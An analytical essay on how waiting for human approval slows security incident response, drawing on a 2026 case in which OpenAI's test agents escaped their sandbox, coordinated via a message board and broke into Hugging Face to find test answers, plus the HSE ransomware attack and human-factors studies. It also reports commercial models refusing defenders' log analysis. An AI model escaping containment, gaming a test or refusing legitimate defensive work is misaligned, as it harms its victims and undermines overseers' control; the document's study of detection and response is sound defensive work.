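A contract can limit the wait and still require approval whenever the client can be reached. Clients in Collaborate mode can authorize Sophos to act by itself if it has phoned every contact on the client's list and nobody has responded. If a client listed three people and Sophos spent five minutes trying each, an eight-hour wait would become 15 minutes. The client accepts the risk that Sophos may isolate the wrong machine when nobody is available to object.

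### Approval's share as the other stages shrink

Even without measurements, arithmetic shows how approval can come to dominate a response without getting any slower. Its share of the total is

A / (D + U + A + E).

Suppose that a company takes 60 minutes to detect an attack, 30 to triage it, 10 to approve a response and 5 to execute it. Approval accounts for about 10 per cent of the 105-minute total. The company then automates the other three stages, reducing each to a minute, while approval still takes ten.

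| Stages cut to 1 minute | Response with approval | Response without approval | Approval's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 min | 95 min | 10% |
| Detection | 46 min | 36 min | 22% |
| Detection and triage | 17 min | 7 min | 59% |
| Detection, triage and execution | 13 min | 3 min | 77% |

Approval's share of the total time rises from 10 to 77 per cent, but removing approval saves ten minutes in every row. As with the clerk's laptop, whether those minutes matter depends on the attacker's speed. If the attacker breaks out after 29 minutes, the company is too late in the first two rows and in time in the last two, with or without approval. If the attacker breaks out after ten minutes, the company is in time only in the last two rows, and only if approval is removed.

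The table keeps approval time fixed at ten minutes, which may be optimistic. An analyst who has investigated an alert for half an hour can answer the approver's questions. If software did the investigating, the approver may have to repeat some of it before agreeing, which would offset part of the time saved in triage. Faster software can also create a queue of actions awaiting approval. If it proposes ten at once and the approver spends two minutes on each, the last one is approved after 20 minutes.

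An unreachable approver raises approval's share of response time even when nothing is automated. Suppose the company with the 105-minute response faces ten incidents. In nine of them the approver answers in ten minutes, but in the tenth the answer takes eight hours. The median wait is still ten minutes, while the mean is 57. Over all ten incidents, approval takes up 570 of the 1,520 minutes of response time, or about 38 per cent.

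## Where did the time go in two well-documented intrusions?

Surveys and company averages combine approval time with time spent in other stages. Investigators who reconstruct a single intrusion usually date each alert and decision, so most of the lost time can be assigned to a stage. Two intrusions have unusually full records. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and in 2021 criminals shut down the computers of Ireland's health service.

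### OpenAI's test agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, escaped the environment, and broke into the company's systems to look for them.

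OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source, and Hugging Face could have removed them from its systems. OpenAI had the earlier chances. The table is based on OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and all times are in UTC.

| Period | What happened | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents take over an internal server, and monitoring software raises an alert | Under 28 h | Detection |
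| 27 June–5 July | Responders investigate, on-call staff advise against stopping the test, and the agents carry on | 8 days | Triage |
| 5–6 July | Responders open an incident, take the server offline and rebuild it | 5 h 26 min | Mostly execution |
| 8–19 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | 11.5 days | Detection |
| 19 July | An alert sounds, and responders begin stopping the tests | 5 h 34 min | Triage and approval, not separated |

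The alert on 27 June was OpenAI's best chance to stop the agents, because it came two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. The responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using the server to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

Instant approval would have changed nothing at that point. OpenAI does not report that anyone proposed stopping the run and waited for an answer. If someone did, the proposal was rejected, and a faster rejection would not have stopped the agents. Software that stopped every run after such an alert would have ended this one, but it would have replaced the responders' judgement as well as any wait for permission. The eight days count as triage time because the staff misjudged how serious the alert was.

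Some employees also had information that did not reach others. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, and the responders found the messages again a month later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware in early July of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication.

OpenAI responded quickly on 5 July. The agents' traffic had knocked the server out the night before, and this time the responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running less than five and a half hours after opening the incident, including any time spent on approvals. But less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet by another route.

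By then OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests, on 7 July. Someone presumably agreed to the restart, and a slower decision would have been better. If the tests had stayed off for another week, the agents running in them could not have entered Hugging Face on 11 July. Waiting for permission slows a defender's response, but it is useful when the action would resume something dangerous. OpenAI now says it wants to make clear who has authority over certain decisions, including approval of restoration.

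The longest gap in the table was caused by a failure of detection. OpenAI noticed nothing while its agents broke into Hugging Face, or for six days after Hugging Face cut them off. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. The two companies did not work out that they were probably investigating the same incident until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved.

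### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The wait for approval may have mattered on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets (from 14:43), gained full control of a host machine (15:59) and created an administrator account (16:48). At 17:34, an agent solved the challenge it had been set.

OpenAI does not say how much of those hours went to triage and how much to approval. If the responders had decided by 14:00 to stop the tests and then waited for permission, that wait allowed most of this to happen. If they understood the alert only at 17:30, approval took at most seven minutes. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, which may also have slowed the response. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends.

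OpenAI's remedies would shorten both stages. It has extended its use of software that scans the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment without anyone else's approval, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

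On 19 July, a notification after 30 minutes and a decision 30 minutes later would have paused the test by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents began reading the secrets. It seems the same rule would also have required a pause on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule changes what happens when people are unsure, since previously the test continued unless someone decided to stop it.

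OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. With that much notice, even an eight-hour wait for an approver would have left time to stop them. But the company is judging its own new system, and it now knows what to look for.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by staff of Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They studied how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July, so their work does not cover what the responders did on 19 July.

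### The weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face published its own timeline on 27 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions the attacker took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Those four and a half days overstate the time Hugging Face had to respond, because the agents performed 4,914 of the actions on other companies' systems before touching Hugging Face, according to Anzenna, a security vendor.

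According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access. So detection, triage, approval and execution together took at most about 58 hours.

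The agents needed much less time. OpenAI reports that they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarized by noze, puts the administrator access at 22:43 on Saturday, 6 hours and 36 minutes after the first command in OpenAI's timeline.

The company in the example of the accounts clerk's laptop needs 26 minutes to respond without approval. Even by the shorter figure, it could have waited six hours for the duty manager and still acted before these agents gained control of the clusters. But the defender had only three minutes to protect the first data the agents took, because they stole it three minutes after uploading a malicious file.

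Hugging Face's software noticed the intrusion, but accounts differ on whether its warnings were combined during the attack. Anzenna, quoting the timeline, reports that the software combined warnings from several systems into "a coherent attack signal", but did not rate the alert as critical and never called the on-call responder. noze reports that the warnings were never combined while the attack was running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlating signals flagged the compromise, which fits Anzenna's account better.

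If Anzenna is right, detection succeeded and the delay came in triage, because rating an alert's severity is part of triage. Anzenna points out that Hugging Face does not say when the alert arose, so the 58 hours cannot be divided between detection and triage.

The number of events made triage harder. Most of the agents' actions failed, but responders had to find the ones that succeeded. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, adds that the early probes were each too weak to trigger escalation. Lee recommends using decoys, as the NCSC does, and authorizing named people in advance to shut agents down. The incident review, which Lee co-wrote, makes the same recommendations.

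Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the company attributes the weekend's delay to slow paging. It has not reported that a responder who knew of the attack had to wait for permission to cut access. Instant approval would probably have saved little time, though there may have been an unreported wait between the first responder's discovery of the attack and the cut-off on Monday.

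The harm done during the delay also depended on the agents' goal, which was to find test answers. Anzenna reports that every destructive command the agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud systems included an instruction to simulate the action without performing it. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. A saboteur who gained the same access to the clusters at 22:43 on Saturday would have had more than 39 hours to use it.

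### Refused by software

Hugging Face's responders gave the attack logs to commercial AI models to find out what the agents had done. The models' safeguards, not a person, blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The Stack quotes Anthropic as admitting on 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face, that it had deliberately set its safeguards to block some requests that were probably harmless.

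The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours, while such work usually takes days. It does not say how long the refusals had delayed the analysis.

A faster approver could not have shortened this delay. It resembles approval latency in that the responders needed permission and did not get it, but no person was considering their request. The refusals came from a policy that another company had set beforehand. They slowed the reconstruction of the attack, which is a different task from cutting the agents off. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves, and to test it, before an attack.

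### Ireland's health service

At 1:00 on Friday 14 May 2021, criminals set off a ransomware program called Conti inside the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. Hospitals began reporting encrypted systems at 2:50. The same day, the HSE switched off all its computer systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet, which removed the attackers' access.

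By then, the attackers had been inside for eight weeks. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, dates the first infection, on a single workstation, to 18 March. The attackers first took over one of the HSE's servers on 7 May, and they broke into seven hospitals between 8 and 12 May.

The first warning in PwC's summary timeline came on 10 May, when a hospital found malicious activity on one of its servers. By that measure, detection took 53 days. PwC found that the HSE had no monitoring capable of effectively detecting and investigating attacks across its network. The antivirus software on the first infected workstation had not been updated for more than a year.

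On 12 May another hospital, which PwC calls Hospital A, told the office of the HSE's chief information officer about malicious activity. On 13 May the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. The HSE did not open an incident or start an investigation in response to either warning. Hospital A's message arrived at least 25 hours before the encryption began, and the HSE lost those hours in triage. Faster approval would not have saved that time, because nobody had yet proposed an action.

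Hospital A and Ireland's Department of Health show that there was enough time to act. Both faced the same criminals in the same week, and on 13 May their staff, with whatever permissions they needed, stopped the attack on their own networks before the ransomware ran. The comparison is imperfect because protecting one hospital is a smaller decision than disconnecting a national health service.

Faster approval could have made some difference after the encryption started. The HSE shut its systems down on the day of the attack, so triage, approval and execution together took at most 21 hours and 10 minutes from the first hospital reports at 2:50. An immediate shutdown might have saved machines that the ransomware had not yet reached, but the attackers had struck almost two hours before those reports. The Stack reports that the attack affected more than 80 per cent of the HSE's computer systems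 and that 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services.

Recovery then took more than four months, far longer than any plausible wait for permission to shut down. The early delay was partly because the HSE had no list of the clinical systems to restore first, so its teams could not begin with the most urgent work. According to The Stack, it also had no written procedures for responding to a cyber incident, which Schwartau's "reaction matrix" was meant to provide.

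### Requests that nobody made

In the Irish case, the need for approval could have delayed an earlier shutdown. If an analyst had responded to the antivirus supplier's email on 13 May by asking to disconnect the national network, the approver would have had to cut doctors and nurses off from patient records, laboratory systems and email because of a few alerts. The approver might well have taken days to agree, or refused. The decision was much easier the next morning, because the ransomware had already disabled many of the systems that a shutdown would have interrupted.

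The analyst might not have known whom to ask, either. PwC found that no senior executive or manager was responsible for cybersecurity overall, and that the organizations sharing the network had varying degrees of control over their own systems. Staff who expect a refusal, or cannot tell who has the authority, may never make the request. The approval rules then delay the response without producing any measurable approval latency, and the delay appears in the timeline as slow triage. PwC also found weak monitoring and inexperienced security staff, so in Ireland it is more likely that staff simply did not understand the warnings. It is harder to tell what led to the on-call advice at OpenAI on 27 June, because the company has not explained the staff's reasons.

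Both cases are also failures, so, like Mandiant's sample, they are biased toward attacks that nobody stopped quickly. A larger collection would probably have the same bias. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, and that METR wants independent investigations of the worst ones. Such investigations would provide better timelines, but not for incidents in which approval worked.

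These two intrusions are also weak evidence about faster attacks, because the attackers left their victims hours or weeks to respond. A prompt defender who waited an hour for permission could still have acted before OpenAI's agents reached the clusters. Microsoft reported a theft from Azure that took five minutes, and the same wait there would have made the response at least 55 minutes late.

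## How quickly can a person answer an alarm or take over from automation?

None of the surveys or incident reports gives a time for approval alone, but researchers in other fields have timed people doing something similar. Drivers of partly automated cars, nurses, pilots and reactor operators all do what engineers call supervisory control. A machine does the routine work while a person watches, and when something goes wrong the person has to notice it, understand it, choose a response and act. An approver goes through the same steps, some of which take far longer than others. In the example of the clerk's laptop, the duty manager has to hear the phone, understand what the analyst is describing, decide whether to isolate the laptop and give an answer.

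### Taking back a car

Takeover time is the time a person needs to resume control after automation asks for help. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers, with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from when the car asked the driver to take over, or when a hazard appeared, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds.

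That average comes from 520 groups, one for each experimental condition, and the group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, and its members' times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 individual drivers aged 20 to 52 in non-emergency situations in a simulator. They drove at 70 miles per hour, sometimes with another task to do. According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those with another task were slower, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton advised designers to plan for the whole range instead of the average, which is also good advice for anyone planning around a human approver.

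Drivers take over from automation more slowly when they have more time. In Zhang and colleagues' data, groups facing an immediate risk of collision averaged 2.25 seconds, while groups with little urgency averaged 3.95 seconds, probably because they checked their mirrors or adjusted their seats first. Similarly, an approver who doesn't know that an attacker is minutes away from reaching a file server has no reason to hurry.

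Practice also helps, with drivers responding about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, the 2.72-second average is probably too short for a driver who has never had to take over before. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

### Control before understanding

Takeover time ends with the driver's first action on the controls, which many of the studies defined as a two-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10 per cent press on the brake pedal. A driver can do either out of habit when a loud tone sounds, without knowing what is ahead. To understand the situation, the driver has to look around, work out what the other cars are doing and predict what they will do next. According to an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe, a fully distracted driver needs at least seven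 seconds to take over successfully, even though the average driver touches the controls in under three. In some studies, drivers given very short warnings responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously.

Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. People lose some of it when a machine makes the decisions for them. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a car navigation task and an expert system that made a varying share of the decisions. When the system failed, people who had left every decision to it took longer to make their next one than people who had been deciding for themselves. Both groups had noticed the basic facts about equally well, but the people who had relied on the system understood less of what the facts meant.

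The same problem could affect an approver whose software investigates every alert. The approver may have seen all the summaries and still need time to work out whether a particular request makes sense. Pressing "approve" takes about a second, so someone who approves a request three seconds after it arrives probably hasn't checked it.

### Four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers allow people time to react to a problem but not to understand it. The aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. False readings triggered it shortly after take-off on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

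According to House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020), US federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds to the kind of fault involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to it in a simulator, and called the condition "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* adds that Boeing put the fault in a less severe class partly because it believed pilots would respond within four seconds. Republican staff took no part in the committee's report, but Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, according to CBS News.

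Four seconds is longer than the average driver needs to take over a car, so it isn't an absurd allowance for a trained pilot's first reaction. But the pilots also had to work out what was wrong. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the American accident investigators, gives no number of seconds, but says that Boeing assumed "immediate" action. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, but had not simulated the other effects of a false sensor reading. On the accident flights, a false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and caused warnings that the speed and altitude instruments disagreed.

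On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about three seconds later. The Lion Air crew repeatedly regained control, countering more than 20 pushes over six minutes, but did not identify the fault in time. Two switches in the cockpit would have stopped the pushes. A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, used the switches and landed.

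### Minutes in a nuclear control room

Nuclear engineers allow much more time. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), sets out how much time must pass before a plant's safety analysis can count on an operator to act. Engineers used an earlier edition to decide whether a safety system could wait for an operator or had to start automatically, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*.

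*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the 1994 times in a table. Operators get more time for rarer events. The table assumes that a single action is enough.

| How often the event is expected at one reactor | Time to diagnose | Time to act | Earliest action counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 2 min | 7 min |
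| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 4 min | 14 min |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 min | 6 min | 26 min |

Diagnosis takes more than 70 per cent of the time in every row. The standard therefore supports the driving studies' conclusion that people take much longer to understand a problem than to act on it.

Most crews should be faster than these cautious design figures, which use the 95 per cent probability level from simulator measurements instead of the average. Some plants use even more cautious figures. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean nuclear engineering company, report that Korean plants assume no operator action for 30 minutes after a certain pipe break, whereas the American design they are based on assumes action after ten minutes. Lee's team considers 30 minutes excessive. The American Nuclear Society replaced the standard in 2019 with one that covers how to calculate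 and validate the time limits for manual actions.

The nuclear rule requires designers to automate any protection a reactor needs within three minutes, because people diagnose problems slowly. For a similar reason, Ghanem's "action envelope" would give security software advance authority to act.

### Noticing the alarm

Before any of this can start, the person has to notice the signal. People get worse at noticing signals the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in Britain in the 1940s, after radar operators began missing submarines late in their shifts. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second. Twelve times every half-hour it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

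Vigilance matters more for a human on the loop than for a human in the loop. Someone who watches software isolate machines all night and has to catch a rare mistake is in much the same position as Mackworth's participants. Someone who must approve each action gets a request, but can still miss it, especially if most earlier requests turned out not to matter.

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward needed no action. When an alarm that might be critical went off with no clinician in the room, the median time until the nurse came in or looked through the window was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. The nurses carried phones,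 and most of these alarms also sent them a text message with the room number and the word "monitor".

The researchers then counted how many alarms needing no action the same patient's monitors had raised in the previous two hours.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous 2 h | Intensive care: median | Intensive care: slowest quarter | Ward: median | Ward: slowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
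| 0–29 | 1.6 min | Over 8.0 min | 9.8 min | Over 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | Over 17.8 min | 11.6 min | Over 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | Over 28.4 min | 8.3 min | Over 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower, which would matter more to a defender than a small change in the median. The last row covers only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, so its figures are rough. After smoothing the data with a statistical model, the researchers estimated a smaller rise in intensive care, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes, and a rise from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward.

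Alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore alarms that are usually unimportant, would explain this pattern. Workload would also explain it, because a patient whose monitor keeps going off may also keep the nurse busy. The study was too small to separate the two explanations.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster responses in three Swedish emergency departments, based on computer records of 396,011 alarms over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and less severe ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour added only about one second to the median for severe alarms. In interviews, some staff nevertheless described alarm fatigue. Almost all thought the whole team shared responsibility for the alarms, so each person could assume that someone else would respond.

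The two studies measured different things. The Swedish staff only had to press a button on the monitor, and some may have done so to stop the noise. They also worked close to the monitors, which made different sounds for severe and minor alarms. The nurses in the American study were outside the room and received a text message with no information about the patient. If these differences explain the gap, a security team could get faster approvals by stating in the request how serious the attack is and naming one person who has to answer.

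### A range for one approval

These results allow a rough estimate of A for a single request. The table separates an approver who is already at a screen and following events from one who is elsewhere and has to be paged.

| Step | Already watching | Paged |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | 3–33 s | 48 s–22 min |
| Get to a computer | None | 0–5 min |
| Understand, decide and answer | 10 s–5 min | 5–20 min |
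| Total | About 13 s–5.5 min | About 6–47 min |

The three seconds for an approver who is watching are close to the average for drivers, but a quarter of the severe alarms in Sweden took longer than 33 seconds to answer. The ten seconds come from Boeing's test pilot, and the five minutes come from the nuclear allowance for diagnosing a common event.

The paged approver's answering times come from nurses, who answered the fastest quarter of intensive-care alarms within 48 seconds and took more than 22 minutes to answer the slowest quarter of ward alarms. Schwartau assumed a person needs five minutes to get to where they can act, but someone who can decide over the phone doesn't need that time. The approver starts out knowing nothing about the attack, so the table uses the nuclear diagnosis times for common to rare events.

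Neither total is a measurement. The highest figures for each step will seldom occur together, so 47 minutes is pessimistic for an approver who answers at all. The table leaves out anyone who sleeps through the page, who could take eight hours. A clear explanation from the analyst could bring a paged approver below six minutes. The duty manager answered the phone and agreed within five minutes, which is quick but possible.

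The difference between the columns is large enough to change outcomes. The clerk's company has less than three minutes for approval before its attacker reaches a second machine. An approver who is already watching may answer in that time, but a paged approver would probably be too late. The destruction in Azure took seven minutes, and a highly automated defender needs three minutes even without approval. An approver who is watching might still stop some of the damage, but a paged approver would answer after about nine minutes at best, when the damage was done.

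### Differences between a car and a security team

Braking unnecessarily usually costs a driver only a few seconds, but isolating the wrong server can do far more harm, so a manager has good reason to ask more questions first. A driver can also see the obstacle getting closer, whereas an approver usually can't see how far the attacker has got. Since drivers take longer when the situation seems less urgent, an approver may take longer than the attack allows. It might help to include a deadline in the request, if the analyst can estimate one reasonably well.

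The participants had advantages that an approver would often lack. Nearly all the driving studies used simulators, where people knew something was likely to happen. Bonafide and colleagues filmed on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., but Sophos found that most ransomware attacks begin outside working hours. Reactor operators train for known kinds of failure and have written procedures for them, while a security team may face an attack its procedures don't cover.

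A nurse or a pilot has to diagnose the problem alone or with a small crew, but an approver receives a proposal from someone who has already investigated, which should make approval faster. If the approver trusts the analyst and the action is familiar, the approver needs much less time to understand the problem. In that case, the nuclear figures are too long, and the wait may be closer to that of a driver who has a few seconds to take over.

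In security, an attacker can set off alarms on purpose, whereas most unnecessary alarms from hospital monitors come from loose sensors or badly chosen limits. The attacker can trigger dozens of harmless alerts, wait until the approver has begun to ignore them, and then start the real attack.

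## How good are experts' decisions when they have only seconds?

The timing studies measured how quickly people acted but mostly did not establish whether they acted well. An approver is there to catch mistakes, so a fast answer helps only if it is usually right.

### Trading accuracy for time

People who hurry make more errors, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. They often describe it with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until there is enough to decide. Suppose the duty manager has to judge whether the clerk's laptop is really compromised. Each fact in the logs pushes the manager toward yes or no. The model keeps a running total that starts at zero, and the manager says yes when it reaches +a and no when it reaches −a. If the laptop is compromised, the total rises at an average rate v, called the drift, which is high when the evidence is clear.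 Noise of size s also pushes it up and down at random. As *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* explains, the total can therefore reach the wrong threshold first, even when the evidence favours the right answer. The formulas are:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

The second formula leaves out the time needed to perceive the evidence and press a button, which *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks* treats as a separate quantity. With v and s both equal to 1, and time in arbitrary units, a higher threshold has these effects:

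| Threshold a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 roughly triples the time and adds 15 percentage points of accuracy. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds more time than the first increase but only 10 points.

Experiments support this account for simple choices. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* reports a memory test in which the estimated threshold was 0.08 when the researchers asked for speed and 0.17 when they asked for accuracy. People also differ in how much evidence they want. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, participants took 2.27 seconds on average and were right 67.4 per cent of the time, and slower participants tended to be more accurate.

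An expert can partly avoid the trade-off between speed and accuracy by getting more out of the same evidence. If experience doubles the drift to 2, a threshold of 0.5 gives 88 per cent accuracy in 0.19 units of time, a quarter of the time the less experienced person needs for the same accuracy.

More time makes decisions worse if an attacker plants enough reassuring signs that the evidence points toward "harmless" on average. The drift then becomes −1, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowers accuracy from 27 per cent to 12, because the expert spends the extra time collecting more false evidence.

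### Recognizing a fire

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) is based on interviews with 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had commanded. The interviews covered 156 points at which an officer could have chosen differently. The officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12 per cent of these points. At 127 of the 156, they recognized the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for that type. The officers estimated that they made 78 per cent of the decisions in under a minute.

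Klein built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In the simplest case, the commander recognizes the type of fire and takes the typical action. If something doesn't fit, the commander first tries to come up with a story that explains it. If the action is in doubt, the commander imagines carrying it out in this building, fixes any flaws, and moves on to the next most typical action only if the first can't be fixed. The commander looks for the first option that works, which is much quicker than finding the best one. Chess players describe something similar. Raab (2026) quotes the grandmaster Vincent Keymer as saying that in a position he knows, "my feeling tells me what to do".

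One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. The officer didn't know why, but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers think the officer noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit the usual pattern of a fire.

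That officer would have had trouble getting the order approved because he or she could give no reason for it. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) lists the need to justify a choice to others among the conditions that favour comparing options deliberately, while time pressure and experience favour recognition. An approval requirement can therefore slow experts before they even make a request, because they have to turn a correct hunch into an argument.

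The interviews are weaker evidence that fast decisions are good. The researchers studied how the officers decided but did not measure whether they were right. They relied on the officers' memories of incidents, some of them years old, and sometimes had to suggest the alternative options because the officers could not think of any. One fire, which burned for a week at an oil pumping station, was unlike anything the local officers had seen. They made many of the decisions in groups and brought in consultants. Nine of the 22 decisions in that fire took more than five minutes, compared with none of the 134 in the other incidents.

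### Chess against the clock

Researchers can check the quality of fast decisions in chess because a strong program can judge every move. Klein describes a test in which 16 skilled players thought aloud about four difficult positions. Grandmasters had rated only 20 of the 124 legal moves as playable, or about one in six. Of the 64 moves the players thought of first, 41 were playable. That is much better than chance and supports the recognition model, but more than a third of the first ideas were still poor.

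Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared fast chess games with ordinary ones and found that skilled players' moves were only slightly worse in the fast games. However, two grandmasters had scored the moves by eye. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, critics pointed out that these scores did not distinguish masters from much weaker players in ordinary games.

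Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program instead of judges to count blunders in games between the same top grandmasters under different conditions. They generally defined a blunder as a move at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's choice.

| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 min | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 s | 6.85 |
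| Blindfold | About as fast as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst considered the increase in blunders from classical to rapid games substantial. Gobet disagrees, because the players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36.5 per cent more blunders. Both readings fit the numbers, since the difference is only about one extra blunder in every 550 moves, but a single blunder can lose a game. Gobet adds that grandmasters often lose through errors too small to count as blunders. In blindfold games, players could not see the position, like an approver on the telephone, but they did not blunder reliably more often than in rapid games.

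Thirty seconds is a long time for a grandmaster. Players can still work out some moves ahead in fast chess, which is the main objection to treating it as pure recognition, as the title of *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) indicates. A study of chess errors, summarized in Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, found that time pressure made almost no difference until players had less than ten seconds for a move. The difficulty of the position mattered far more. If one more of five available moves was a blunder, the error rate rose about as much as if the player's rating had been 600 points lower, roughly the gap between a promising amateur and the best players in history.

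Part of a strong chess player's advantage seems to come from slow thinking, which haste prevents. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) found that the difference in two players' skill predicted the result less well as the time limit got shorter, both in games on an online server and in world championship matches. This is evidence against the idea, which the small rise in grandmasters' blunders might suggest, that strong players rely mainly on fast recognition and so lose less from hurrying than weaker players do.

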